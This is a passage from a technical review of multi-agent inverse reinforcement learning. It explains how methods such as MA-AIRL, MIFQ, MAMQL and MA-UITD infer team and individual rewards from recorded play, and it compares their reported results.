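$$\sum_i Q^{i,\pi}(s,\pi(s))\;\ge\;\sum_i Q^{i,\pi}(s,\mathbf{a})\quad\text{for every joint action }\mathbf{a}$$

This inequality contains only the sum of the agents' rewards, so the recordings give no information about how the total is divided. Lin and colleagues choose among the possible divisions using a prior, a probability distribution over rewards chosen in advance, and search for the most probable rewards that satisfy the inequalities. They know no such linear conditions for the two equilibria with the highest total, so there they require only that the behaviour be an equilibrium, and choose among the remaining rewards partly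 by how close the recorded play comes to the best joint outcome.

If the agents share a reward, four of the five assumptions are equivalent, because the joint action with the highest shared reward is also a Nash equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The exception is the adversarial equilibrium. With a shared reward, it would mean that neither agent could change the reward by acting differently on its own, which is a poor description of a team. The choice among the other four matters only when the agents have individual rewards, for instance when one agent gives up some of its own reward to raise the total.

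Each of these four assumptions adds information that a plain Nash equilibrium lacks. The noisy hunters' behaviour fitted a misleading game in which hunting stag together was worth 3 each and hunting hare together 4. Assuming that (Stag, Stag) is the best the pair could do rules out this game. The adversarial assumption instead rules out the actual Stag Hunt, where a hunter loses 3 if the partner switches to hare, and allows the misleading game, where the hunter loses nothing.

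The same extra information does harm if the team has settled on a poor equilibrium. In the earlier example, the cooks serve four soups when both carry onions around the counter, but would serve six if both passed them across. An observer who assumes a utilitarian strategy must conclude that carrying is at least as good as passing, and a team trained on the resulting reward would have no reason to switch. An observer who assumes only a Nash equilibrium can't tell which is better, but the correct reward remains feasible. Lin and colleagues say that the observer has to know which assumption holds, because it can't be inferred from the actions alone.

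Assuming that the demonstrators play a noisy equilibrium avoids assuming that the team found the best solution, but it requires that they make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more reward. In numerical tests, Villin and Dimitrakakis found inference difficult when play was nearly random, because it then depends little on the reward, and when play was nearly deterministic, because it then contains few mistakes.

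### Demonstrators who are still learning about each other

For teams that have not yet settled on an equilibrium, such as people who have just met, Wu and colleagues model what each agent believes about its teammate. Their method, MIRL-ToM, takes its name from "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others want and believe. The designer first writes a list of possible reward functions for the teammate, called profiles. After each recorded action $a$, the method updates the probability $b(m)$ of each profile $m$ by Bayes' rule:

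$$b'(m)\;\propto\;P(a\mid m)\,b(m)$$

It then applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to one agent at a time. While fitting that agent's reward, it simulates the teammate according to the beliefs the agent would have held at each step.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated search-and-rescue task with two agents, a Medic and an Explorer. Both search a grid for victims, and the Medic prepares each victim for evacuation. The two must then stand in the same place and evacuate the victim at the same moment. The demonstrators were programs with known rewards, and they produced 16 recordings of 25 steps each.

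When the method assumed that the teammate had the opposite of its true goals, the reward weights never settled, probably because a Medic simulated beside an Explorer who avoids evacuations can't reproduce the recorded evacuations, whatever the Medic's own reward. The designer can at least tell from such a failure that an assumption is wrong. When the list included the true profile, the opposite one and random behaviour, the opposite profile had a very low probability by the end of the recordings. When the list lacked the true profile but included related ones, such as an agent that cares only about its own tasks, the learned rewards still led to similar behaviour.

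The weights themselves were less accurate. The Medic's true reward gave evacuating a weight of 0.63 and waiting 0.03, but the method estimated 0.25 and 0.27, even when it used the Explorer's true reward. Since the Medic often has to wait for the Explorer before an evacuation, a reward for waiting explains much of the same behaviour as a reward for evacuating. A team trained on these weights might waste time if evacuations no longer required two people.

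In a further test, the demonstrators began without knowing each other's goals and updated their beliefs as they worked. The learned rewards again reproduced the behaviour closely. But Wu and colleagues did not fit the same recordings with a method that assumes known goals, so it is unclear how much modelling the beliefs helped. The demonstrators also formed their beliefs the way the method assumes, which real people may not do.

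### Separating an agent's own reward from its concern for others

A person may help a colleague out of kindness or because the helpful action happens to suit that person too. The difference matters to a designer who wants to build a kinder partner, or to put the same person in another team. Villin and Dimitrakakis describe it with an altruism weight $w_i$ for each agent. In a group of $n$ agents, agent $i$ maximises

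$$R^i(s,\mathbf{a})=r^i(s,a^i)+\frac{w_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}r^k(s,a^k)$$

where $r^i$ is its own reward. An agent with $w_i=0$ is selfish, and one with a negative weight gains when others lose. If every weight is $n-1$, all agents maximise the total and the game is fully cooperative. If every weight is $-1$, the rewards sum to zero. The model assumes that the agents know each other's own rewards and that an agent cares equally about everyone it works with.

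Suppose a chef steps away from the pot whenever a colleague approaches. The chef may want the colleague's soup to succeed, or may simply like standing on the other side of the room. For agents with logit noise, the ambiguity is visible in the condition that their policies satisfy:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s)=r^i(s,a^i)+\frac{w_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\bar r^k(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^i(s')\mid s,a^i\big]-V^i(s)$$

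Here $\bar r^k(s)$ is teammate $k$'s average own reward in state $s$. It does not depend on what agent $i$ does at that step, so altruism affects the choice of action only through the value of later states. But an observer can explain the choice without later states by setting $V^i$ to zero and assuming that each chef gets an immediate reward from each action, proportional to the logarithm of how often the chef takes it. With two chefs, the observer can then pick any altruism weights whose product is not exactly one and restore the fit by adding an amount to each own reward that depends only on the state. More recordings of the same two chefs would therefore not help identify the weights.

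Recording the chef with a different colleague does help. If the colleague has no interest in soup, a chef who steps aside out of kindness has less reason to do so, whereas one who likes the other side of the room will still go there. Villin and Dimitrakakis turn this into a condition on two groups $g$ and $g'$ that both contain agent $i$:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma T^{g}_{a_1}&I-\gamma T^{g'}_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma T^{g}_{a_k}&I-\gamma T^{g'}_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

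The matrix $T^g_a$ contains the probabilities of each next state when agent $i$ takes action $a$ and its teammates in group $g$ behave as recorded. An action-dependent change to agent $i$'s own reward goes undetected only if it is equivalent to potential shaping in both groups. If the teammates behave identically in the two groups, the matrix that combines both groups has equal left and right halves, its rank is at most $|S|$, and shaping with any potential function goes undetected. If the rank is $2|S|-1$, only shaping with a constant potential goes undetected.

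Their main theorem concerns $n+1$ agents who play in groups of $n$. If each agent appears in two groups that satisfy the rank condition, the agents' behaviour determines every altruism weight exactly and each agent's own reward up to a constant. Three groups can be enough, which for two-person games means the three possible pairs of three people.

The proof shows that if agent $i$'s altruism weight is wrong, no other part of the model can compensate for the error. The value function can absorb only constants. A change to agent $i$'s own reward would be the same in every group, even though the teammates differ. Rescaling the teammates' own rewards could compensate in agent $i$'s groups, but it would then predict the wrong behaviour for the teammates themselves. The proof requires the teammates' own rewards to vary with the state or action, because otherwise altruism and indifference produce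 the same behaviour.

The theorem also depends on the assumption that an agent is equally altruistic toward every partner. A chef who is kind to one colleague and resents another would violate this assumption, and regrouping would then treat two different altruism weights as one. The rank condition is also hard to check, because the designer has only estimates of how the agents behave.

### Inferring both from recordings

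Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods. The direct method draws candidate rewards and altruism weights, computes the noisy equilibrium for each group, and compares it with the recordings. Computing equilibria is slow, and the method also needs each candidate to predict a single equilibrium, which is guaranteed only if there is enough noise.

The preferred method avoids computing equilibria by working in two steps. It first samples policies that could have produced each group's recordings. It then samples own rewards and altruism weights under which those policies are nearly stable. The probability of a candidate falls exponentially with the gap

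$$\Delta(\pi)=\max_i\sum_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^i(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\sigma^i(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

where $\sigma^i$ gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda Q}$, with $Q$ averaged over the teammates' actions, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The gap is zero exactly when the policies form a noisy equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis say that this removes the need to assume a behavioural model, but the noisy equilibrium remains the standard against which the method judges each candidate. It tolerates departures from that standard, and it does not need to know $\lambda$, for which it uses a prior as well.

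The experiments used randomly generated three-player games with 512 states and five actions. Four agents were available, so there were four possible groups of three. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps in total. The comparison included MAMQL and MA-AIRL, two earlier methods that infer a reward for each agent, adapted to the same reward model. These two received recordings of only one group but were also given the true noise level. An altruism error of 1 corresponds to random guessing.

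| Method | Altruism error, four groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not run | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | not run | 3.313 |

The two-step method's lead over its rivals is smaller when all of them learn from one group, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from having recordings of several groups. The direct method did well with one group, even though one group can't determine altruism. The prior and the requirement that own rewards lie between 0 and 1 probably supplied the missing information. In further tests by Villin and Dimitrakakis, the estimates of own rewards were no better than guessing when the prior on rewards was nearly uniform. Adding groups did not always help, because a fixed number of recordings leaves fewer for each group.

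The second experiment used a small kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef's own reward came from delivering soup, another's from cooking it, and the third's from both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0. The methods learned from 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with a program that maximised that chef's learned own reward plus a multiple of the partner's, which they varied from −8 to 8. They measured how well the remaining chef did, compared with a program that knew the true rewards.

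With three pairs, the two-step method had an error of 0.025 in the remaining chef's value, and its program became more helpful as the altruism setting rose. With one pair, its error was 0.330. MAMQL's was 0.450, and raising its program's altruism setting did not help the partner and sometimes did harm. The altruism setting multiplies the program's estimate of what the partner wants, so if the estimate is wrong, a higher setting makes the program pursue the wrong goal more strongly.

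Behavioural cloning had the largest error, 0.548, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because a copied policy has no altruism setting to adjust. Cloning matched the actions of the program with the true rewards more closely than both methods that learned a reward from a single pair did. Only the method that used all three pairs matched them more closely than cloning.

All the demonstrators were programs that played noisy equilibria, as the theory assumes. The methods were also given the transition probabilities, and the kitchen had only 3,420 states. Villin and Dimitrakakis chose environments about as large as they could handle without neural networks. In a workplace where people already rotate between shifts, recording different groups may take little extra effort, but the method would still need to work in much larger environments.

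### Imperfect demonstrators

Noisy equilibrium models treat mistakes as random and costly mistakes as rare. A demonstrator who doesn't know a better way exists makes the same costly mistake every time. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, deal with such cases for a single agent. They assume that the designer can state an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible behaviour. A reward $r$ is then feasible if

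$$\max_{d}\;r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\;\le\;\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every demonstrator }k$$

where $d_k$ records the discounted frequency of each state and action in the demonstrator's behaviour, and the maximum runs over the frequencies that any policy could produce. Each added demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set.

If some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and their limits are tight, the optimal policy is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. Kim and colleagues also prove that none of the demonstrators needs to be near-optimal if together they cover enough different parts of the task. Every seriously wrong reward must then conflict with the limit of at least one demonstrator.

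They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew of one portal and ignored the others. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. Under a reward fitted by maximum entropy, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. With all 20 demonstrators, 19 ignore any given portal, and the maximum entropy fit treats this ignorance as a preference. The feasible set method requires only that each demonstrator's total loss be small, so it does not have to explain every action as good.

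If the designer sets a limit too low, the set of possible rewards excludes the true one, and if the limits are too high, almost any reward fits. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when they are unknown. Their approach would carry over to a team with a shared reward if the designer treated the joint action as a single agent's action. If the agents had individual rewards, the designer could not tell from a limit on the team's total loss which member had played badly.

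Often the designer does not know which recordings are good. In *MisoDICE*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) mixed 200 expert and 1,000 poor recordings of teams fighting in the video game StarCraft II and removed the labels. A language model compared pairs of recordings using information such as the units' health and positions. A second program learned a reward from these comparisons, and Bui and colleagues used that reward to rank all the recordings. They treated the top-ranked recordings as expert play, then trained policies to imitate the mixture with more weight on expert-like behaviour.

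These policies had the highest average score on nearly every map. On a map where two units face 64 opponents, they scored 16.4, compared with 12.6 for the best version of behavioural cloning and 14.0 for a baseline that learned a reward from the comparisons and trained a team on it. The results were best when Bui and colleagues labelled about 200 recordings as expert, which was the true number. A designer would not normally know this number, but the scores varied only moderately with other choices. The language model could not usefully judge recordings of simulated robots, so a rule-based judge compared those instead.

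MisoDICE learns policies and uses its reward only to sort the recordings, but a designer could sort recordings the same way before inferring a reward. This would remove consistently incompetent play, which would lead a noisy equilibrium model to infer the wrong preferences. It could also remove good players' occasional mistakes, which that model relies on. The method also ranks whole recordings, so it may place a competent agent's play among the poor ones because of weak teammates.

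## Fitting a reward function to the demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a full reinforcement learning problem for every reward it considers. For a team, it would have to compute an equilibrium for each reward, which is practical only in very small games. Newer algorithms avoid solving the full problem for each reward. Adversarial methods alternate between adjusting the reward and the team's policies, a little at a time. Inverse Q-learning fits a Q-function, then calculates both a policy and a reward from it. Methods based on successor features, which predict what an agent will encounter, can learn a reward from the demonstrations without a simulator.

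All these algorithms assume some form of logit noise, so they can learn only what noisy behaviour reveals about a reward. When several rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, design choices such as a penalty on large rewards or the inputs to a neural network determine which one the algorithm returns.

### Adversarial training: MA-AIRL

The maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues contains a constant $Z$, a sum over all possible trajectories that nobody can compute in a large environment. Around 2017, researchers working on the single-agent case trained a policy to generate likely trajectories and estimated the sum from those. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) extended this approach to Markov games with an algorithm called MA-AIRL.

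A team presents an additional difficulty. The definition of an equilibrium lists conditions that the policies must meet, but it gives no formula for the probability of a joint action, so there is nothing to maximise. Yu and colleagues therefore model the team's choice as a process. The agents take turns, and each one looks at what the others have currently chosen and revises its own action with logit noise:

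$$P(a^i\mid \mathbf{a}^{-i})\;\propto\;e^{\lambda R^i(a^i,\,\mathbf{a}^{-i})}$$

After many rounds, the probabilities of the joint actions stop changing. Yu and colleagues call the result a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a game with many steps, Q-values replace the one-step rewards.

If the agents share a reward in a one-shot game, this process gives each joint action a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$, as if a central controller chose for the whole team. But the model describes agents who respond to each other's current action, while the noisy hunters with $\lambda=1$ choose separately and hunt stag about 94 per cent of the time, whatever the other one is doing. If the model fitted their play perfectly, its reward for stag would be about 2.76 higher than for hare even when the partner hunts hare, whereas in the actual game it is 1 lower.

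The probability of a joint action still has no simple formula in general, but there is one for the probability of one agent's action given the other agents' actions. Yu and colleagues maximise the product of these conditional probabilities, $\prod_i \pi^i(a^i\mid\mathbf{a}^{-i},s)$, called a pseudolikelihood. If the model is correct, this gives the same answer as maximising the full likelihood once there are enough recordings.

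To carry out the fit, MA-AIRL trains a classifier for each agent, called a discriminator. It estimates the probability that a state and joint action come from the demonstrators and not from simulated play:

$$D^i(s,\mathbf{a})=\frac{e^{f^i(s,\mathbf{a})}}{e^{f^i(s,\mathbf{a})}+q^i(a^i\mid s)}$$

Here $q^i$ is the agent's current policy and $f^i$ is a neural network. Suppose a soup is finished, and the demonstrators serve it 90 per cent of the time while the current policy serves it 30 per cent of the time. If both reach this state equally often, the best discriminator has $e^f=0.9$ for serving, so $D=0.75$. The agent's training reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f-\log q$, or about 1.1 for serving. This makes the policy serve more often. Once it also serves 90 per cent of the time, $D$ is one half and the training reward is zero.

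At that point $f$ measures how good an action is compared with the alternatives, including its later consequences in this particular environment. To separate the reward from these consequences, MA-AIRL builds $f$ from two networks:

$$f^i(s,a^i,s')=g^i(s,a^i)+\gamma h^i(s')-h^i(s)$$

The network $h$ is meant to absorb potential shaping, and MA-AIRL returns $g$ as the learned reward. For a single agent, the same construction recovers the true reward up to a constant under suitable assumptions. But $g$ depends on the agent's action as well as the state, so it can also absorb some of the shaping, and behaviour alone doesn't determine how the shaping is split between the two networks.

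In each training iteration, MA-AIRL runs the current policies in a simulator, updates the discriminators, and then improves the policies by reinforcement learning on the discriminators' signals. The simulator can be a black box, so the designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL in simple simulations where agents move around a plane. In one task, three agents had to cover three landmarks. The demonstrators, programs trained on the true reward, scored −43.2, and random policies scored −391.3. With 200 recordings of 50 steps each, MA-AIRL's policies scored −47.5. MA-GAIL, an earlier adversarial method that outputs only policies, scored −52.8. Both methods started from cloned policies.

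In a competitive task, MA-AIRL's rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL's discriminators. The discriminators scored lower partly because they become uninformative as the policies improve. MA-AIRL fits a separate reward for each agent even if the team shares one. In the cooperative tasks, these rewards were highly correlated with each other, although Yu and colleagues did not build in the assumption that the agents were cooperating.

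### Using symmetry to need fewer recordings

Collecting demonstrations from several robots is expensive, so in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) create extra ones by rotating and reflecting each recording. If robots chase a target across an open floor, turning the whole scene by 90 degrees also turns the correct movements by 90 degrees, while distances stay the same. With four rotations and four reflections, one recording becomes eight. They add the transformed copies to the demonstrations and train the discriminators on transformed versions of both recorded and simulated behavior. The technique works with existing adversarial methods, and they report good policies from fewer demonstrations, including on physical robots.

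They also prove that using symmetry never raises an upper bound on the error in the learned reward, though this does not guarantee that the error falls. The proof requires both the environment and the demonstrators' policies to be symmetric. A team that follows a convention can violate this requirement. If two cooks always walk clockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen, a reflected recording shows them walking anticlockwise. The enlarged data would contain both conventions equally often, and a method that fits each cook separately could produce cooks who collide.

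### Calculating a reward from a Q-function

Adversarial training can be unstable, because the reward and the policies keep changing in response to each other. Inverse Q-learning avoids this by fitting only a Q-function. The idea comes from IQ-Learn, a single-agent method that Garg and colleagues published in 2021. With $\lambda=1$, a noisy agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the value of a state, including a bonus for randomness, is

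$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

The Bellman equation says that an action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Solving it for the reward gives the inverse soft Bellman step:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

Suppose a cook at the serving hatch has a Q-value of 3 for serving and 1 for waiting. The cook then serves 88 per cent of the time, and the state's value is about 3.13. If waiting leaves the state unchanged and $\gamma=0.99$, the reward for waiting is $1-0.99\times3.13$, or about −2.1. If serving leads to a state worth 2, the reward for serving is about 1.0.

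Every Q-function therefore implies both a policy and a reward. IQ-Learn looks for the Q-function that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward that the Q-function implies for the demonstrators. The second is the most any policy could earn under that reward, including the bonus for randomness. Maximizing the objective gives a Q-function under which the demonstrators come as close as possible to the best achievable result.

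Potential shaping leaves this objective unchanged, because subtracting a potential from all the Q-values in a state changes the objective's two terms by amounts that cancel. Implementations usually add a penalty on large rewards, which helps determine which of the equally good rewards the algorithm returns.

### MIFQ: one Q-function for the whole team

The simplest way to apply IQ-Learn to a team is to treat the joint action as a single action, but ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions in every state. Fitting a separate Q-function for each agent is feasible but ignores how the agents depend on each other. *Inverse Factorized Soft Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2024) proposes a compromise, MIFQ, for teams with a shared reward.

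In MIFQ each agent has a Q-function that depends only on what that agent observes and does. Two further networks, $M_Q$ and $M_V$, combine the individual values into team values:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=-M_Q(-Q^1,\dots,-Q^n),\qquad V_{\text{tot}}=M_V(V^1,\dots,V^n)$$

The weights of these mixing networks depend on the full state of the game but are never negative, so raising one agent's value cannot lower the team's value. The best joint policy for the training objective therefore consists of each agent's own logit policy. The agents can train together with full information and later act separately, each using only its own observations.

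Bui and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in the agents' Q-values, so it has no misleading local maxima. They note that the proof requires the agents' Q-functions to be independent of each other. Their implementation uses one network for all agents, so the proof doesn't cover it. They also say that the solution is unique, which does not follow from concavity alone. For example, if the mixing networks add up the individual values, potential shaping again leaves the objective unchanged.

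MIFQ was tested on SMACv2, a set of StarCraft II battles with randomised teams and starting positions, and on Gold Miner, in which two teams compete to collect gold. Every method learned from 4,096 recordings, and all except behavioural cloning also had access to the simulator. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Task | Demonstrators | Behavioural cloning | IQ-Learn for each agent | MA-AIRL | MIFQ |
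|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, Protoss, 5 against 5 | 86.7 | 19.5 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 72.7 |
| StarCraft, Terran, 10 against 10 | 81.7 | 6.2 | 14.1 | 2.3 | 72.7 |
| StarCraft, Zerg, 10 against 10 | 76.3 | 9.4 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 59.4 |
| Gold Miner, hard | 69.8 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 17.2 | 39.8 |

With only 128 recordings, MIFQ won 41.4 per cent of the five-against-five Protoss battles, while behavioural cloning won 17.2 per cent and MA-AIRL 0.8 per cent. MIFQ had no such advantage in one of the simpler worlds, where three agents had to cover three landmarks and it scored −24.2 to cloning's −20.5.

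These results concern policies, and Bui and colleagues did not test whether MIFQ finds the right reward. It is also unclear which quantity a designer should use as the reward. An earlier version, *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, applies the inverse Bellman step to each agent's Q-function, which gives one reward per agent. For a shared reward, the natural candidate is $Q_{\text{tot}}-\gamma V_{\text{tot}}$, with $V_{\text{tot}}$ taken at the next state. But as Bui and colleagues point out in the later version, the soft value equation cannot generally hold both for each agent and for the team. MIFQ keeps it for each agent, so a new team trained on this shared reward might not learn to play like the demonstrators.

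MIFQ also needs discrete actions, because $V$ sums over all of them. The earlier version describes a variant for continuous actions that alternates between training the Q-function and training a separate policy. This brings back some of the difficulty that inverse Q-learning was supposed to remove.

### MAMQL: averaging over the teammates

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, address games in which each agent has its own reward. Their method, MAMQL, learns a Q-function for each agent that averages over what the others might do:

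$$\bar Q^i(s,a^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}^{-i}\sim\pi^{-i}}\big[Q^i(s,a^i,\mathbf{a}^{-i})\big]$$

Agents that move at the same time cannot see each other's current action, so they would base their choice on this average. Averaging also turns each agent's problem into a single-agent one, to which the IQ-Learn objective applies. The inverse Bellman step then gives the agent's reward for each of its own actions, averaged over its teammates' actions.

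MAMQL trains another network, whose averages must match, to get a reward for joint actions. With two agents and five actions each, this gives five equations for 25 rewards in each state, so the network's structure and the penalty on its outputs determine the rest. Haynam and colleagues expect the agents' rewards to become nearly identical in a purely cooperative game, but the equations don't require this because each agent's behaviour constrains a different set of averages.

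The objective can in principle work from recordings alone, but Haynam and colleagues got better results by also running the current policies in a simulator. They tested MAMQL in three environments. Gems is a grid world where a red agent and a blue agent each collect gems of their own colour for a reward of 1. Purple gems are worth 6, but only if both agents stand on purple gems at the same time. The other two environments were an Overcooked kitchen and a road intersection with four cars. The table shows average returns.

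| Task | Demonstrators | MAMQL | IQ-Learn with joint actions | MA-AIRL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gems, per agent | 14.42 | 13.05 | 11.45 | 2.04 | 4.45 |
| Overcooked | 24.3 | 13.23 | 8.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Intersection | 1.72 | 1.71 | 0.31 | −1.62 | −0.14 |

Haynam and colleagues say that MAMQL outperforms previous multi-agent methods in reward, sample efficiency and reward recovery, "by often more than 2-5x". For average returns, the margin depends on the comparison. MAMQL earned more than six times as much as MA-AIRL in Gems. The strongest alternative was Haynam and colleagues' own extension of IQ-Learn to joint actions, and MAMQL earned 1.1 times as much as it did in Gems, 1.6 times as much in the kitchen and 5.5 times as much at the intersection. MAMQL's advantage in training time was more consistent. It needed between 4,000 and 13,000 simulated episodes, while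 the joint-action version of IQ-Learn needed between 31,000 and 45,000 and MA-AIRL needed about 100,000.

The kitchen was still difficult. Both cooks earn 10 points each when a soup is delivered. If the returns add up both cooks' points, as Haynam and colleagues define them, the demonstrators served about 1.2 soups per game and MAMQL about 0.7. Behavioural cloning also scored surprisingly low, given that Carroll and colleagues' clones learned to cook from a few human games using hand-designed features. Haynam and colleagues' demonstrator was a program with a memory, and a clone that sees only the current state may be unable to copy it.

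### Successor features: learning from recordings alone

A hospital or a laboratory may have recordings of a team but no simulator in which to try out new policies. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) introduced inverse temporal-difference learning, which does not need a simulator. Like Abbeel and Ng's method, it represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r=\Phi\cdot w$, but it learns the features as well as the weights. The features $\Phi$ are the same for every demonstrator, and the weights $w$ describe what each demonstrator wants.

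The successor features $\Psi(s,a)$ are the discounted amounts of each feature that the demonstrator will encounter after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The Q-value is $\Psi\cdot w$. Suppose a cook's successor features are 0.9 soups and 12 steps of walking, and the weights $w$ are 20 per soup and −0.1 per step. The Q-value is then $18-1.2=16.8$.

The method alternates between two objectives. A behavioural cloning loss adjusts the forecasts and weights until the logit policy based on $\Psi\cdot w$ predicts the recorded actions. A temporal-difference loss then finds features that are consistent with the forecasts:

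$$\Phi(s_t,a_t)\approx\Psi(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\Psi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

For example, if a forecast drops from 1.3 soups to 0.3 in one step, the feature for that step must be about 1, so the cook has just served a soup. Ordinary temporal-difference learning instead learns forecasts from known features. Both losses use only recorded states and actions. Filos and colleagues prove that the features they recover explain the behaviour but are still subject to potential shaping.

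*MA-UITD*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, extends this method to Markov games and continuous actions. The forecasts for each agent depend on its own action, averaging over its teammates' actions. MA-UITD needs no separate model of the teammates, because the recorded next states already reflect their choices. This assumes that each agent's expectations about the others are correct, which may not be true of people who have just met.

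With continuous actions, a logit policy would require an integral over all possible actions. MA-UITD replaces this with a contrastive loss. For each recorded action it draws $K$ alternatives and minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{q^+/\tau}}{e^{q^+/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{q_k^-/\tau}}$$

where $q^+$ is the Q-value of the recorded action, $q_k^-$ are those of the alternatives, and $\tau$ sets how noisy the agent is. With $\tau=1$, a recorded action worth 2 and alternatives worth 1, 0 and 0, the fraction is about 0.61. Raising the recorded action's value or lowering the others reduces the loss.

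The alternatives are actions that the same agent took at other moments, so when the loss is minimized, an action's value reflects how much more often the agent takes it in this state than in general. If an agent drifts left everywhere, the loss would therefore learn little of its preference for going left. Accounting for how often each alternative is drawn can correct this, but MA-UITD's loss doesn't do so. Discrete actions avoid the problem because MA-UITD compares the recorded action with every possible action.

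The second loss is the temporal-difference loss, applied to the averaged forecasts and to features of the state in which the agents arrive:

$$\big\|\bar\Psi^i(s_t,a^i_t)-\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma\bar\Psi^i(s_{t+1},a^i_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

The learned reward for agent $i$ is $\Phi(s)\cdot w^i$. All agents use the same features, so a designer who knows that the team shares a reward could give every agent the same weights. This would use information that MA-AIRL and MAMQL do not. Zhang and colleagues let the weights differ in their tests.

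### MA-UITD's results

Zhang and colleagues compared MA-UITD with MA-AIRL and MAMQL on three tasks with discrete actions, using 500 to 4,000 recorded episodes per task. In Simple Spread, two agents try to cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, one agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. The third task is a version of Gems in which collecting a purple gem ends the episode.

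| Result | Demonstrators | MA-UITD | MA-AIRL | MAMQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, team return | −21.6 | −21.8 | −22.1 | −28.1 |
| Simple Push, return of the agent seeking the landmark | −7.2 | −7.3 | −7.9 | −7.4 |
| Simple Push, return of the adversary | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.04 | 0.47 |
| Gems, return per agent | 3.58 | 2.95 | 0.52 | 2.59 |
| Gems, purple share of gems collected | 50% | 45% | 0% | 51% |
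| Simple Spread, correlation of learned and true reward | – | 0.94 | 0.64 | −0.14 |

The returns are weak evidence about the learned rewards, because MA-UITD's policy comes directly from the Q-values it fits to the recorded actions. With discrete actions, that fit is a form of behavioural cloning with an added consistency requirement. A return of −21.8 shows that MA-UITD copied the demonstrators well, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a new team on the finished reward. They also did not compare MA-UITD with plain behavioural cloning, so it is unclear how much the consistency requirement contributed.

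The correlations are more relevant. In Simple Spread, MA-UITD's reward for reaching a landmark rose when the other agent was already at the other landmark, as it should when the agents need to spread out. MAMQL's rewards differed markedly between the two agents, although the true reward was shared. However, the task suited MA-UITD. The true reward depends on the state in which the agents arrive, and MA-UITD can represent only rewards of that kind. The reward network also received only the distances between agents and landmarks and between the two agents, which are what matter for the score. Zhang and colleagues report that all three methods had the same information.

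In half of the Gems recordings, both agents cooperated to collect purple gems, and in the other half they competed for their own gems. MA-AIRL learned only the competitive play, probably because the game resembles the Stag Hunt. An agent that goes for a purple gem alone gets nothing, so policies that learn by trial and error while the reward is still changing can easily settle on collecting their own gems. MA-UITD and MAMQL both reproduced the mixture of cooperative and competitive play, though MAMQL's share of purple gems varied much more between training runs.

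With continuous actions, MA-UITD did less well, and no other method was compared with it. It scored −36.8 in Simple Spread, where the demonstrators scored −33.3, and both of its agents scored clearly below the demonstrators in Simple Push. In Gems it earned 3.98 per agent, more than the demonstrators' 3.34. Since the demonstrators cooperated only half the time, the learned policies may have cooperated more often, which would be better for the team but make them less accurate copies. The learned rewards' correlations with the true rewards ranged from 0.34 to 0.83.

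### Why the rankings differ

MAMQL far outperformed MA-AIRL in Haynam and colleagues' tests but did clearly worse than MA-AIRL in Simple Spread. In Gems, MA-AIRL earned about 14 per cent of the demonstrators' return in both sets of results. The two sets conflict mainly because MA-AIRL does well in worlds like those Yu and colleagues designed it for. Zhang and colleagues also generated the Simple Spread recordings with Yu and colleagues' training program, which may have made the demonstrators easier for MA-AIRL to imitate.

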